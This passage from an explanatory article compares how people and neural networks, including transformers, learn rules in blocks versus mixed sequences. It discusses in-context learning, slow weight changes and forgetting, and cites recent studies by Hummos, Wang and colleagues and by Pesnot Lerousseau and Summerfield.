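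The small network preferred blocks because it had been trained on simple rules taught in blocks. Its results show that one network can produce both human patterns, but not why people have them. The language models are better evidence on why people have them, because nobody had trained the models to prefer blocks.

Learning in context fits the finding that people learn simple rules, such as Flesch's leaf and branch rules, better in blocks. Weight changes fit the finding that people learn better from a mixture when no simple rule is available, and Russin and colleagues suggest that a mild form of catastrophic forgetting may contribute to this advantage. But people in Flesch's experiment had to keep the first rule through 200 trials with the second, a long time to hold something in working memory, so they had probably also stored it in a more lasting form.

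In-context learning could also explain the lumpers. A learner who works out the rule from recent trials will have just seen 120 trials of rule B when the old plants return, and would apply rule B without having overwritten anything.

However, when a network solves a problem in context, it makes few errors, so its weights change little and it remembers less once the examples are gone. Russin and colleagues link this to experiments in which people who learned quickly, with few items to hold in mind, later remembered less than people who had more items to hold in mind. A rule learned this way might disappear completely after new learning because little of it was ever stored, rather than because anything erased it.

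*A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* (Hummos, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with this distinction built in. A few fast units track the current situation, while the weights change about 500 times more slowly. When the situation changes, the fast units adjust to correct most of the error, so the network does not have to relearn its weights. On a story task like the one with the cafés, the network, like people, learned well when each kind of story came in blocks and badly when the two kinds alternated. Standard recurrent networks could learn from the alternating stories but had trouble with blocks.

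This network avoids much of the overwriting without a hippocampus or replay, but it must spend long enough in each situation to learn that there are two. When the stories alternated, its fast units learned an irrelevant detail instead.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. They trained 530 people and a set of transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on the same rule-learning task, then tested whether each learner could apply the rule to new cases or recall old ones. People and transformers responded in very similar ways to changes in how varied and how repetitive the training examples were. This is good evidence that the balance between learning a rule and memorising examples depends on similar conditions in both, though it doesn't show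 what they lose when they learn something else.
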